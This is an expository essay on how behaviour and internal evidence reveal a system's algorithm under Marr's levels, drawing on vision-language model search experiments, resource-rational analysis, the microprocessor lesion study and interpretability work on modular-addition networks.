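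A standard explanation is that people register colors and shapes across the whole image in parallel, but have to attend to objects one at a time to solve the *binding problem* of working out which color goes with which shape. When people have to answer quickly, they sometimes combine features wrongly, which is called an illusory conjunction. For example, they may report a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

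Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, compared two ways a model might represent objects. A *conjunctive* code has a separate representation for every combination, such as "red square", while a *compositional* code reuses the same "red" for every red object and the same "square" for every square one. With eight colors and eight shapes, a conjunctive code needs 64 representations and a compositional code needs 16. A compositional code also lets a model apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things, but the features of different objects can get mixed up when the model processes many at once. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* adds that objects should interfere more when they share more features.

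Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on images with up to 50 distractors. All four models were perfect at pop-out search however many distractors there were. When the target shared features with the distractors, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The models also counted up to about five objects well but did much worse with six or more. People have a similar limit when they have no time to count one by one.

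A more specific test used *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which two share a color and two share a shape. Given a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model that mixes up the features might report a yellow X. When the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects, they made the most errors on the scenes with the most triplets. They also did better when there was less opportunity for interference between objects. For instance, GPT-4v's accuracy at naming all the features in a puzzle rose from 85% to 100% when the researchers divided the objects among separate images. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the models process objects in parallel using compositional representations.

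### Later tests

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, found that vision-language models differ considerably in visual search. They asked models which quarter of an image contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. When the target had its own color, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time whether there were few distractors or nearly a hundred. When the target shared its color with distractors, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right 68% of the time when the target had its own color, but this was a much smaller improvement over its accuracy when all the digits were the same color than GPT-4o showed. Llama 3.2 90B did poorly throughout. A finding about one vision-language model may therefore not hold for another.

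Burden and colleagues say their tests primarily target Marr's computational level. This kind of evidence seems to fit the algorithmic level better, since compositional and conjunctive codes are two ways of solving the same problem.

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), Budny, Ghods and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, that models lack people's ability to examine an image step by step. They showed people and four models sets of six figures and asked which figure broke a geometric rule the others followed. Models tended to do worse on rules that took people longer (*r* = −0.73 across 37 geometric concepts). They found related patterns in counting and in judging whether a rotated letter was a mirror image.

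This explanation is largely compatible with that of Campbell and colleagues, since people are thought to avoid interference by examining objects one at a time. Both groups found that models count objects better when each has its own color, but they explain this differently. Campbell and colleagues attribute it to reduced interference between the objects' representations. Budny and colleagues had predicted it because a model that reasons in words can more easily keep track of objects with different descriptions. Both groups asked the models to describe the image before giving a number. If the benefit of color disappeared when models had to answer immediately, that would favor the explanation based on words.

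Newer models have overcome some of these limits. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 items, GPT-4o was right only half the time, no better than guessing, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. Accuracy revealed little about how these two models searched, so Wick counted their *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text that a model generates before it answers, as a substitute for response time.

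GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each added item when the target was present, and hardly any more in pop-out search. People's response times show a similar pattern. For both measures, a rising line does not prove that items are checked one by one, and Wick notes that a model may simply write more about a busier image. Claude Opus 4.8 used only a handful of tokens on most trials, so its token counts reveal little about how it searches.

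### Does a similar pattern of errors mean a similar algorithm?

The largest direct comparison is *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues gave the same images to 1,250 people and three small Google models that answered without reasoning first. Each had to decide whether an image of 4 to 256 items contained a plain yellow square, or a plain yellow cube in the 3D version. Across 18 combinations of distractors and image type, the models' error rates correlated strongly with people's error rates (*ρ* = 0.82) and even more strongly with people's response times (*ρ* = 0.91).

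These correlations are weak evidence of a shared algorithm. A textured yellow square looks more like a plain yellow square than a blue circle does, so it will be a more confusing distractor for almost any system that works from images. Two systems can have trouble with the same images because the images are hard, even if the systems use different algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues found a more informative test, one on which different algorithms should perform differently. In one condition, the target, a yellow square, was among yellow circles and blue squares. In another, the distractors also included blue circles. With 128 items, the first display has 65 yellow items, including the target, and the second has 43. The second was easier for people, probably because they searched only the yellow items, but harder for the models. This is good evidence that the models did not filter by color in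 the same way, although a larger model that reasons before answering might.

People and models also differed when the target was absent. In all but the easiest searches, people took longer to decide that a target was absent than that it was present, but they were more accurate when it was absent. In the hardest 3D search, the models missed up to 79% of the targets but almost never reported one that was absent. In the search among yellow circles and blue squares, with 256 items, they missed few targets but wrongly reported one in more than half of the images that had none. The models seem to have defaulted to one answer when the image became too complex. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that simpler models often default to answering that the target is absent.

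This makes search accuracy alone weaker evidence of interference. If half the images contain a target, a model that always gives the same answer will be right half the time, just like one that completely confuses the features. The triplet results are stronger evidence, because a default answer of yes or no cannot explain why descriptions contain more errors when objects share more features. But errors can have other causes, such as the effect of word probability on what language models write.

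Wick also found differences between people and the newer models. In people, each added item increases response time by about 26 milliseconds when the target is absent and 9 when it is present, presumably because they have to check more items to be sure the target isn't there. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern when searching for a red T, using about 3 extra tokens per item when the target was absent and 5 when it was present. But when all the letters were black, it used 12.5 extra tokens per item when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, so the reversal is not a general feature of how GPT-5.5 searches.

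A test with tilted and vertical bars gave a clearer difference. People easily spot a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also find it easy to tell when there isn't one. This was the hardest case for both models. GPT-5.5 always answered correctly but used far more tokens than when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on only 51 of 100 trials, compared with 96 when it had to rule out a vertical bar. The wording of the question also changed from "tilted" to "vertical", which may have contributed to the difference.

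The error patterns suggest that some models, when they answer without reasoning, have difficulties like those of hurried people, and for similar reasons. But the finer differences suggest that these models don't search as people do.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) checked the explanation by examining the internals of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL. The model's representations of colored letters were closer to a compositional code than to a conjunctive one, and in a search it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. So the inference from errors was right about this model's code.

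The researchers also trained copies of the model to use different methods. One copy learned to answer directly, while another learned to give the coordinates, color and shape of each object before answering. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target. When the researchers added more targets, which should have made the task easier, only the copy that listed objects still did well. In a counting task, after training on images with up to ten objects, the direct copy fell to 0% accuracy on larger numbers, while the other still counted well. The direct method had apparently relied on statistical regularities in the training images, which nobody could have told from its accuracy on images of the same kind.

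## Levels added between problem and algorithm

Comparing errors helps researchers choose only among algorithms they have already thought of, and Marr's scheme gives little guidance on how to find candidates. Researchers have since proposed several additions to the scheme. Some describe more than an input-output function but less than a complete algorithm, and each relies on a somewhat different kind of evidence.

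### Predicting a system from its knowledge and goals

Computer engineers describe the same machine as circuits, as logic and as a program. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed one more level above the program, which describes a system as an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. A single rule connects them: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. For example, if a friend knows where the restaurant is and wants to meet us there, we expect her to turn up, even if we don't know how she remembers the address.

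Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that this rule yields the agent's behavior. Representations belong to the program level. One person may remember the address as a picture and another as a sentence, but both have the same knowledge. Anderson's re-encoding argument isn't a problem for the knowledge level, because an agent's knowledge stays the same when its encoding changes.

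Most of the evidence for a prediction at this level comes from surroundings that both the agent and the observer can see. The agent's goals are internal, but Newell thought that they were fairly stable, that observers could infer them from behavior, and that human adults could sometimes state them. Different combinations of knowledge and goals can still explain the same behavior, as with the beliefs and stakes of Khan and Lund. If the friend doesn't arrive, she may have forgotten where the restaurant is, or she may not have wanted to come.

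Unlike Anderson's rational analysis, Newell's rule doesn't assume that people do what is best. If two actions both lead to the goal, the rule allows either. It also doesn't resolve many conflicts between goals. Newell's example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is the princess's rival, whom he would have to marry. The princess knows what is behind each door and signals to him which one to open. Even an observer who knew everything she knew and wanted could not predict her signal. Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete for this reason, and thought that whole ranges of behavior could be described only at the level of programs.

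Another gap arises because the knowledge level ignores the reasoning needed to reach conclusions. It treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it knows, so anyone who knows arithmetic would also know the prime factors of every 200-digit number. Newell accepted this as a limitation of an approximation. The approximation works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but badly for predicting what someone will conclude from a new set of axioms after a few minutes' study.

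### What information a system draws on

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a level between Marr's first and second, which he called level 1.5. An explanation at this level specifies what information a system draws on to compute a function, but not how the system computes it.

Another philosopher, Gareth Evans, illustrates the difference with a language of ten names and ten verbs, which make 100 sentences such as "Ann runs". One speaker has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately, while another knows the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both understand all 100 sentences, so they have the same input-output function, but they draw on different information.

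Learning and forgetting can show which speaker is which. If the second speaker learns a new name from one sentence, that speaker also understands nine other sentences with the name. If the same speaker forgets what "runs" means, they lose all ten sentences that contain it. The first speaker gains and loses sentences one at a time. A speaker with 100 separate entries could imitate the second speaker if an extra mechanism changed ten entries whenever one of them changed. But that mechanism would have to use the fact that the ten sentences share a word, which is the information that distinguishes the second speaker from the first.

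Level 1.5 therefore describes something inside a system that behavior can often reveal. It doesn't specify whether the second speaker looks up the name or the verb first, or in what form the meanings are stored. Whether a vision-language model uses a compositional or a conjunctive code is much like a level 1.5 question.

### Learning and evolution

Poggio's 2012 revision of the framework added levels for learning and evolution above the computational level. He argued that we should understand how an individual could learn a computation from experience, and how evolution produced a species that can learn it, as well as what the organism computes and how. The attraction was partly practical, since someone who understood how a child learns to see might build a machine that learned to see without a programmer spelling out the steps.

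These levels add evidence about a system's history, such as what it has practiced, the order in which its abilities appeared and how it extended them to new cases. History can help identify which function a system computes when a finite record of its behavior fits several. A child who has memorized the sums up to 10 + 10 will probably fail on 47 + 38, while a child who has practiced carrying will probably succeed, even if their past answers are identical. History is also relevant to one of the assumptions that Anderson found implicit in Marr's work, that something forced the system to adopt a good solution. Learning and evolution are the obvious candidates, and researchers can study whether they were strong enough to do so. But history is seldom enough to identify the resulting algorithm, because two children can learn different methods from the same lessons.

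### Kinds of question and grains of description

In *Marr's Three Levels*, the philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991) doubted that there are three levels at all. He argued that moving down Marr's scheme combines two changes. One is a change of grain, in which we break a step into smaller steps. The other is a change of context, in which we stop describing a part by its role in the whole and describe it on its own. For example, the same air valve in a carburetor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it just a valve removes the context but doesn't change the grain.

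The number of grains depends on the system, and there may be many between the function and the hardware. Someone who adds by columns treats "add 7 and 8" as a single step. That step may itself be an algorithm, such as counting up from 7, and counting may break down further. McClamrock suggested asking three questions at each grain: what the procedure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what carries out its basic steps. The answer to the last question may be another procedure rather than anything physical.

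In a 1985 dispute, the psychologist Donald Broadbent held that neural network models described only the implementation of mental processes, while James McClelland and David Rumelhart insisted that their networks were at the algorithmic level. In McClamrock's view, both sides could have been describing algorithms at different levels of detail, which would have defused the dispute.

McClamrock's objection seems right, and it implies that the question of what behavior reveals about "the algorithm" is too vague to answer. For example, response times may show that someone adds by columns but not how they get from 7 and 8 to 15.

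*From cacophony to hierarchy*, a September 2026 framework for assessing AI consciousness, splits Marr's implementation level into three: a system's physical causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. It includes a level only if some serious theory holds that consciousness depends on it and the next coarser level can't express the difference. It equates Marr's computational level with input-output behavior, although it also describes that level as the system's goal.

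That equation leaves out Marr's "why". In the new framework, each coarser level describes the same system as the finer ones but in less detail, so a system's algorithm determines everything above it. An algorithm determines the input-output function, but not whether that function suits its task, as the imaginary world of spiky objects illustrates. The framework includes the environment only at its fifth and finest level. This does little harm when sorting theories of consciousness, some of which are about behavior alone, but it would matter more to someone who used the framework to ask what a system's behavior is for.

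### Putting a price on computation

None of these revisions gives a researcher a recipe for finding algorithms. The most developed attempt to supply one starts from what Newell left out, the work of thinking. Anderson's rational analysis had a step for the costs of computation, but it called for as few assumptions as possible. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, proposed leaving costs out of the computational level altogether and then adding them in stages. *Resource-rational analysis* derives the algorithm that makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. It has four steps:

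1. Describe the problem and its ideal solution, ignoring any limits on computation.
2. Assume a set of basic operations, each with a cost, and consider the algorithms that combine them to approximate the ideal solution.
3. Find the algorithm that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with people's behavior, then revise the assumptions or replace the basic operations with more realistic ones.

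The first step is Marr's computational level. The basic operations in the second step are a simplified version of what Pylyshyn called the functional architecture. A researcher might begin by assuming only that people can imagine possible outcomes, and later ask how they do that and what resources this takes. Each round produces a description closer to a real algorithm, so the rounds form a series of levels rather than one.

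Lieder and Griffiths (2020) present resource-rational analysis as a way to narrow down the infinitely many mechanisms that could produce any behavior. Some psychologists narrow the choice by asking what the mind is able to do, and others by asking what it would be rational to do. Either constraint alone leaves too many possibilities, so resource-rational analysis uses both. Its standard comes from AI research, where a program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Every machine can meet this standard, even if no real machine can be perfectly rational, because the standard only compares programs the machine can run.

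### The value of a computation

Thinking is worthwhile if it improves a decision by more than it costs. Griffiths and colleagues express this as the value of a computation:

VOC(*c*) = E₁[ max over *a* of E₂[ *Q*(*s*, *a*) ] ] − cost(*c*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *c* is a sequence of basic operations, such as imagining three possible outcomes, and cost(*c*) is the time and energy it takes.
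- *a* is an action, and *s* is the current state of the world.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect, now and later, from taking action *a* in state *s*.
- *B* is what the agent believes after the computation.
- E₂ is an average over *P*(*Q*, *S* | *B*), the probabilities that an agent with belief *B* gives to the possible rewards *Q* and states *S*. The agent takes the action for which this average is highest.
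- E₁ is an average over *P*(*B* | *c*), the probabilities of the beliefs that *c* might lead to. The agent needs this average because it can't know what it will conclude before it has done the thinking.

A sequence of operations is resource-rational if no other available sequence has a higher value.

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, one of which will save ten minutes. Each is equally likely to be the faster route, so choosing at once saves five minutes on average. Thinking about the traffic would leave the driver 80% sure of one route, and taking that route would save eight minutes on average. The value of thinking is therefore eight minutes minus the time spent thinking, so the driver should think if it takes less than three minutes. If more thought would only raise 80% to 85%, it would save another half a minute on average, so the driver should continue only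 if it takes less time than that.

### Sampling as a mental process

The ideal solution to a problem often requires far too much computation. For example, there are more than 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner would consider every grouping. Statisticians have the same difficulty and have invented many approximations. Cognitive scientists have used these as hypotheses about how people think, and a model of a mental process derived from one is called a *rational process model*.

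Many of these models sample a few possibilities at random, drawing more probable ones more often, instead of weighing every possibility. One method, the particle filter, keeps a set of possible groupings and updates them as each new object arrives. It comes close to the ideal when the set is large, but with a small set the first few objects have too much influence, because the method may have dropped a grouping that later objects would have supported. People's judgments can also depend on the order in which they see things, and researchers can use the size of this effect as a clue to the limits people work under.

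*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that people often base decisions on very few samples. In one study, people learned two categories and then sorted seven test items into them. The proportion of people who put an item in the first category almost exactly matched the probability that a Bayesian model gave by averaging over every possible rule. But each person seemed to have picked one rule, or a few, and applied it to all seven items. In another study, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The middle guess was close to the Bayesian answer, but the guesses were spread out much as if each person had drawn baking times at random from the right distribution.

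However, the group can look Bayesian even if nobody in it has the right beliefs. A person who has baked only two cakes and remembers both might make the same guess as a person who knows all about cakes but thinks of only two. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that some data fit both explanations, including their own data on people's guesses of product prices. They favor sampling because a person's two guesses are less alike when more time passes between them. The two guesses are also less alike in people with low working memory capacity, who presumably find it harder to remember and reuse their first samples. Fixed, mistaken beliefs would not explain either result as easily.

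### When one sample is best

Deciding from one sample sounds careless, but Vul and colleagues showed that it can be the best policy. Suppose option A is right with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. An ideal agent always chooses A and is right 70% of the time. Another agent draws an odd number of samples and chooses the option that most of them favor. If *p* is the probability that A is right and *q* is the probability that most samples favor A, this agent is right with probability

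*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

With one sample, *q* is 0.7, so the agent is right 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). With five samples, *q* rises to about 0.84 and accuracy to about 63.5%. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches 70%. The first sample improves on guessing by 8 percentage points, and the next four together add only 5.5.

Now suppose that samples take time. Each correct choice pays a dollar, a wrong one pays nothing, making a choice takes two seconds and drawing a sample takes a tenth of a second:

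| Samples per choice | Correct | Choices per hour | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,800 | 900 |
| 1 | 58% | 1,714 | 994 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 1,565 | 960 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 1,440 | 914 |

The agent that draws one sample earns the most. The agent that draws five makes better choices but too few, and one that waited until it was certain would never choose. The best number of samples depends on how long each takes: at half a second the agent should guess without sampling, and at a fiftieth of a second it should draw seven.

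The probability of 0.7 is unusually favorable to extra samples. Sampling would not help at all if A were right half the time, and one sample would be enough if A were always right. Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities and found that, when a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best unless acting takes at least about ten times as long as sampling. They think ratios near ten are reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation.

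### From an error to a cost

In experiments on *probability matching*, people repeatedly choose between two options, one of which is correct more often. Many choose each option about as often as it is correct. If one option is correct 70% of the time, they choose it on 70% of trials and are right only 58% of the time, although they could be right 70% of the time by always choosing it. Psychologists have long regarded this as an error. An agent that draws one sample per choice behaves the same way.

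If we assume that people sample, and that they draw the best number of samples, we can use their apparent errors to estimate how long a sample takes. A person who matched probabilities would appear to be drawing one sample, which, with the payments and two-second choices in the table, is best only if a sample takes between about 0.06 and 0.32 seconds. Someone who chose the better option 84% of the time would appear to be drawing five samples, which is best only if each takes between about 0.025 and 0.036 seconds. Under a theory of ideal choice, both people are making mistakes, and we would learn nothing about their minds from the difference.

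The same reasoning applies to *anchoring*, people's tendency to start from a first guess and adjust it too little. The analysis of probability matching assumed that people can draw perfect samples, which is itself a hard computation. Griffiths and colleagues describe a further round of analysis that replaces the perfect sample with an operation that takes less computation, proposing a small change to the current guess and then accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the first guess is off by 100, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error on average. The first adjustment removes 20, the second 16, and the fifth only about 8. If the effort of each adjustment counts as much as 10 units of error, it is best to stop after four, with an error of about 41. Doubling the reward for accuracy would justify three more adjustments, reducing the error to about 21. We should therefore expect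 someone who uses effort sensibly to be biased toward the starting point, and the bias should shrink when accuracy matters more.

Vul and colleagues tested a similar prediction for probability matching. For each of 25 published studies, they calculated how much people stood to gain by always choosing the better option and estimated how many samples would account for people's choices. The two were correlated (*r* = 0.61), so people tended to come closer to the ideal when more money was at stake.

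This supports the idea that people adjust how much they think, but it doesn't support the simple calculation in the table. If every payment doubled, every figure in the last column would double, and one sample would still earn the most. To predict more thought at higher stakes, the calculation would have to weigh the payments against something that doesn't grow with them, such as mental effort. Many theories would also predict that people try harder when they can earn more.

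### Costs fitted after the fact

Inferring computational costs from choices has the weakness that Khan and Lund illustrated. A person may draw one sample because sampling is slow, or because the reward means little to them. Multiplying the costs and rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which algorithm is best. If modelers can also choose the basic operations, they have a great deal of freedom to make behavior look resource-rational.

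Rare disasters show how much freedom a sampling theory can have. An agent that draws one sample will overlook a 1% risk of ruin 99% of the time, and one that draws five will still overlook it 95% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could avoid this by drawing extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this kind of explanation for the *availability bias*, people's tendency to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. Sampling can therefore explain why someone ignores a rare disaster, if they draw few samples, or worries about it too much, if they oversample extreme outcomes. Either explanation could be correct, but neither has much support unless the theory specifies beforehand which kind of sampling people will use.

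Vul and colleagues also note that people don't always seem to rely on a few samples. In perception and movement, people's decisions are often much closer to the ideal. A modeler can say that samples take less time or effort there, which may well be true, but that claim needs evidence other than the better decisions.

### Building outward from the algorithm

The psychologist Bradley Love thinks this approach starts at the wrong level. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015), he argues that computational-level theories are too easy to adjust after the fact to serve as a foundation, and that an approximation to such a theory is no less arbitrary.

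Love's other objection is that people fall short of the ideal for reasons besides limited capacity. The approximations Love discusses treat capacity as "a single lever" that sets how many samples a person draws. But young children, old people and patients with brain damage probably don't differ from healthy young adults along one scale, and giving a healthy adult a second task probably won't make them perform like a patient. Love also cites tasks in which people do worse when they think more. These tasks are a serious difficulty because the formula for the value of a computation implies that extra thinking can't make decisions worse on average if the agent's beliefs are sound, though it can take more time or effort than it's worth.

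Love proposes that researchers work from the inside out, starting with a model of the algorithm, testing it against choices and response times, and then comparing it with brain activity at the level below and rational theories at the level above. For example, when people learn categories of birds, they might compare a new bird with the individual birds they remember, as in *exemplar models*, or with an average bird, as in *prototype models*. Psychologists had debated for decades which model was right for a classic laboratory task, and both fitted people's choices extremely well. In 2013, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love fitted both models to the choices and found that the exemplar model's changing internal states matched the changes in brain scans more closely.

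Another study used a learning model to find a pattern of brain activity that a standard analysis had missed. People learned a rule for sorting items, along with a few exceptions. Activity in the medial temporal lobes, a region important for memory, did not differ significantly between exceptions and ordinary items. The researchers then used the model to calculate, for each trial, how strongly the item was recognized and how large the correction was after feedback. Activity in the region followed recognition strength when the item appeared and the size of the correction when the feedback came.

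The brain scans supported an exemplar model over another model that behavioral data could not distinguish from it. This is good evidence for exemplars in that task, but not evidence against resource-rational analysis. Griffiths and colleagues point out that exemplar models can be interpreted as a form of sampling, in which the remembered examples are the samples. Researchers can therefore arrive at the same model by starting from either the problem or the algorithm. Love's own group has used a particle filter to analyze brain scans, treating the filter's operations as mental processes without relying on its rational justification.

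Having only one quantity to adjust is also less of a problem for resource-rational analysis in general than for the sampling models Love had in mind. The second step of the analysis allows any number of basic operations, each with its own resource demands, so it can distinguish a patient who has trouble storing information from a child who has trouble comparing it. But each added demand gives the modeler another parameter to adjust, which strengthens Love's first objection.

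### Measuring the limits first

Andrew Howes, Richard Lewis and Alonso Vera had already proposed a way to reduce this freedom in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints* (2009). They argued that theorists should specify the limits of the mind and the rewards of the task, work out which strategy would bring the most reward, and only then look at what people do, rather than choose a strategy because it fits the data. As Griffiths and colleagues describe it, the limits in this tradition are concrete claims about human psychology, whereas resource-rational analysis usually starts from the resources used by a more abstract kind of computation.

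In one of their cases, people respond to two signals in a fixed order, as fast as they can. Response times vary from trial to trial, so a person who leaves too small a gap between the responses will sometimes reverse them, while a large gap wastes time. If the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, aiming for a gap of 100 milliseconds will produce about 2% reversals. Someone whose gaps vary twice as much has to aim for 200 milliseconds to keep the same reversal rate. An experimenter who sets the penalty for a reversal and has measured each person's variability can calculate each person's best gap before the main experiment begins.

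If people's gaps match these predictions, the experimenter can't have obtained the match by adjusting the costs. The experimenter also can no longer explain a mismatch by an unknown cost. The same method would improve the account of probability matching. A researcher could estimate from one task how long a sample takes, then use that estimate to predict how many samples the same people will draw in another task with different payoffs and a different time between choices.

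The method still depends on behavior for most of its measurements, and it assumes that a limit measured in one task applies in the next. That assumption could fail if a person's responses vary less when they attend to two signals, or if they handle the pair as a single combined response. The method also assumes that people have practiced enough to find the best strategy. Someone who leaves too long a gap on the first day may not have learned yet how short it can safely be.

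## What looking inside a system adds

Brain scans helped Mack, Preston and Love choose between two models that fitted people's choices equally well. Scans give only a coarse picture of the brain, so observing and altering every part of a system might remove the remaining ambiguity. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* on a computer chip that engineers already understand.

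### The microprocessor

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Atari's game console used an almost identical version. Another team had photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a program could simulate the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviors. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip as it started each one.

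One of their methods was the lesion study, in which neuroscientists examine what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. The researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, which might suggest that the chip has transistors dedicated to particular games, such as Donkey Kong.

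A processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor passes a carry from one binary column to the next, and of the games tested, only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up. Removing the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong. The experiment would correctly show that the game depends on the transistor but wrongly suggest that the transistor is specific to that game, since a game that wasn't tested might need the same carry.

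Recording the transistors' activity was no more helpful. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording present was directly involved in setting the brightness. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out real signals, including the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but revealed little about how the chip runs a program.

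The study doesn't show that evidence from inside a system is useless. The wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that anyone who had a hypothesis about the right structure could test it fairly easily. Their methods produced a great deal of data about the implementation level without suggesting an algorithm.

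### Reading out and intervening

Researchers have complete access to an artificial neural network. Each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an *activation* in response to an input. Researchers can read and change these activations.

To read information out of a network's activations, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts some quantity from them. If a probe can predict whether a sum involves a carry, then the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Whether 47 + 38 involves a carry depends only on the 7 and the 8, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from any activations that record those digits, even if the network looks up its answers in a table. Similarly, the transistors whose activity varied with brightness did not control the picture.

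Researchers intervene by changing an activation while the network is running and checking whether the answer changes. The input and the weights stay the same, so the intervention must have caused any difference in the answer. Without an intervention, an activation might be correlated with the answer only because both depend on the input.

Removing a part can show that the system needs it, but not what it contributes. An *interchange intervention* can test a more specific hypothesis about what the part contributes. Suppose we think a certain activation represents the carry. We run the network on 47 + 38, copy that activation, and insert it while the network is adding 41 + 13. If we are right, the network should output 64 instead of 54. If the activation represents the last digit of the total, the output should be 55, and if the network doesn't use the activation at all, the output should still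 be 54.

Researchers can repeat this with many pairs of sums and calculate how often the network gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts, which is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This measure tests strong equivalence more directly than response times do, because it tests the intermediate steps themselves.

### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. The networks all gave perfect answers, but examining their internals suggested that they used two different procedures.

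Both procedures begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is a fixed angle. The procedure called the *clock*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, then adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

A network can multiply by using *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how it combines information from different inputs.

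The *pizza* procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, which is on the same line through the center. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so the line that the midpoint falls on determines the total. The network can ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on by computing absolute values, which ordinary neurons can do easily.

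This procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the totals are 8 and 10. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers cause almost as much trouble. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

A network gives every possible answer *c* a score and chooses the answer with the highest one. For a single circle, the two procedures predict these scores:

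- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The clock and the pizza both give the correct answer the highest score, except that the pizza scores every answer equally when *a* and *b* are exactly opposite. The clock's score for the correct answer is always 1, but the pizza's depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. On a 12-hour clock, the pizza's score is 1 if they are the same, about 0.71 if they are three hours apart and 0 if they are opposite.

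Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. Their measure, *distance irrelevance*, is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the numbers, and close to 1 if distance hardly matters. It was 0.17 for a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They also measured how similarly a score responds to small changes in the representations of *a* and *b*. The responses should be the same in the pizza, which averages the representations, but generally not in the clock, which multiplies them. The similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

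They concluded that the first network used the pizza procedure and the second used the clock. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks of a given size switched quite sharply from one procedure to the other.

Distance irrelevance depends only on the scores, which are outputs, so an observer who could see the scores could calculate it without opening the network. Similarly, a psychologist can learn from how confident people are as well as from what they answer. The other measure requires access to the inside because it depends on the network's representations of the numbers.

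### One algorithm or two?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about a large number into problems about its factors. For example, one can find a total on a 91-hour clock from the total's remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the total must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 has both remainders.

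The theorem can't break up a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle rules out answers that are far from the correct one on that circle, but not those near it. The circles arrange the numbers differently, so an answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. A few circles are enough to single out the answer, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size.

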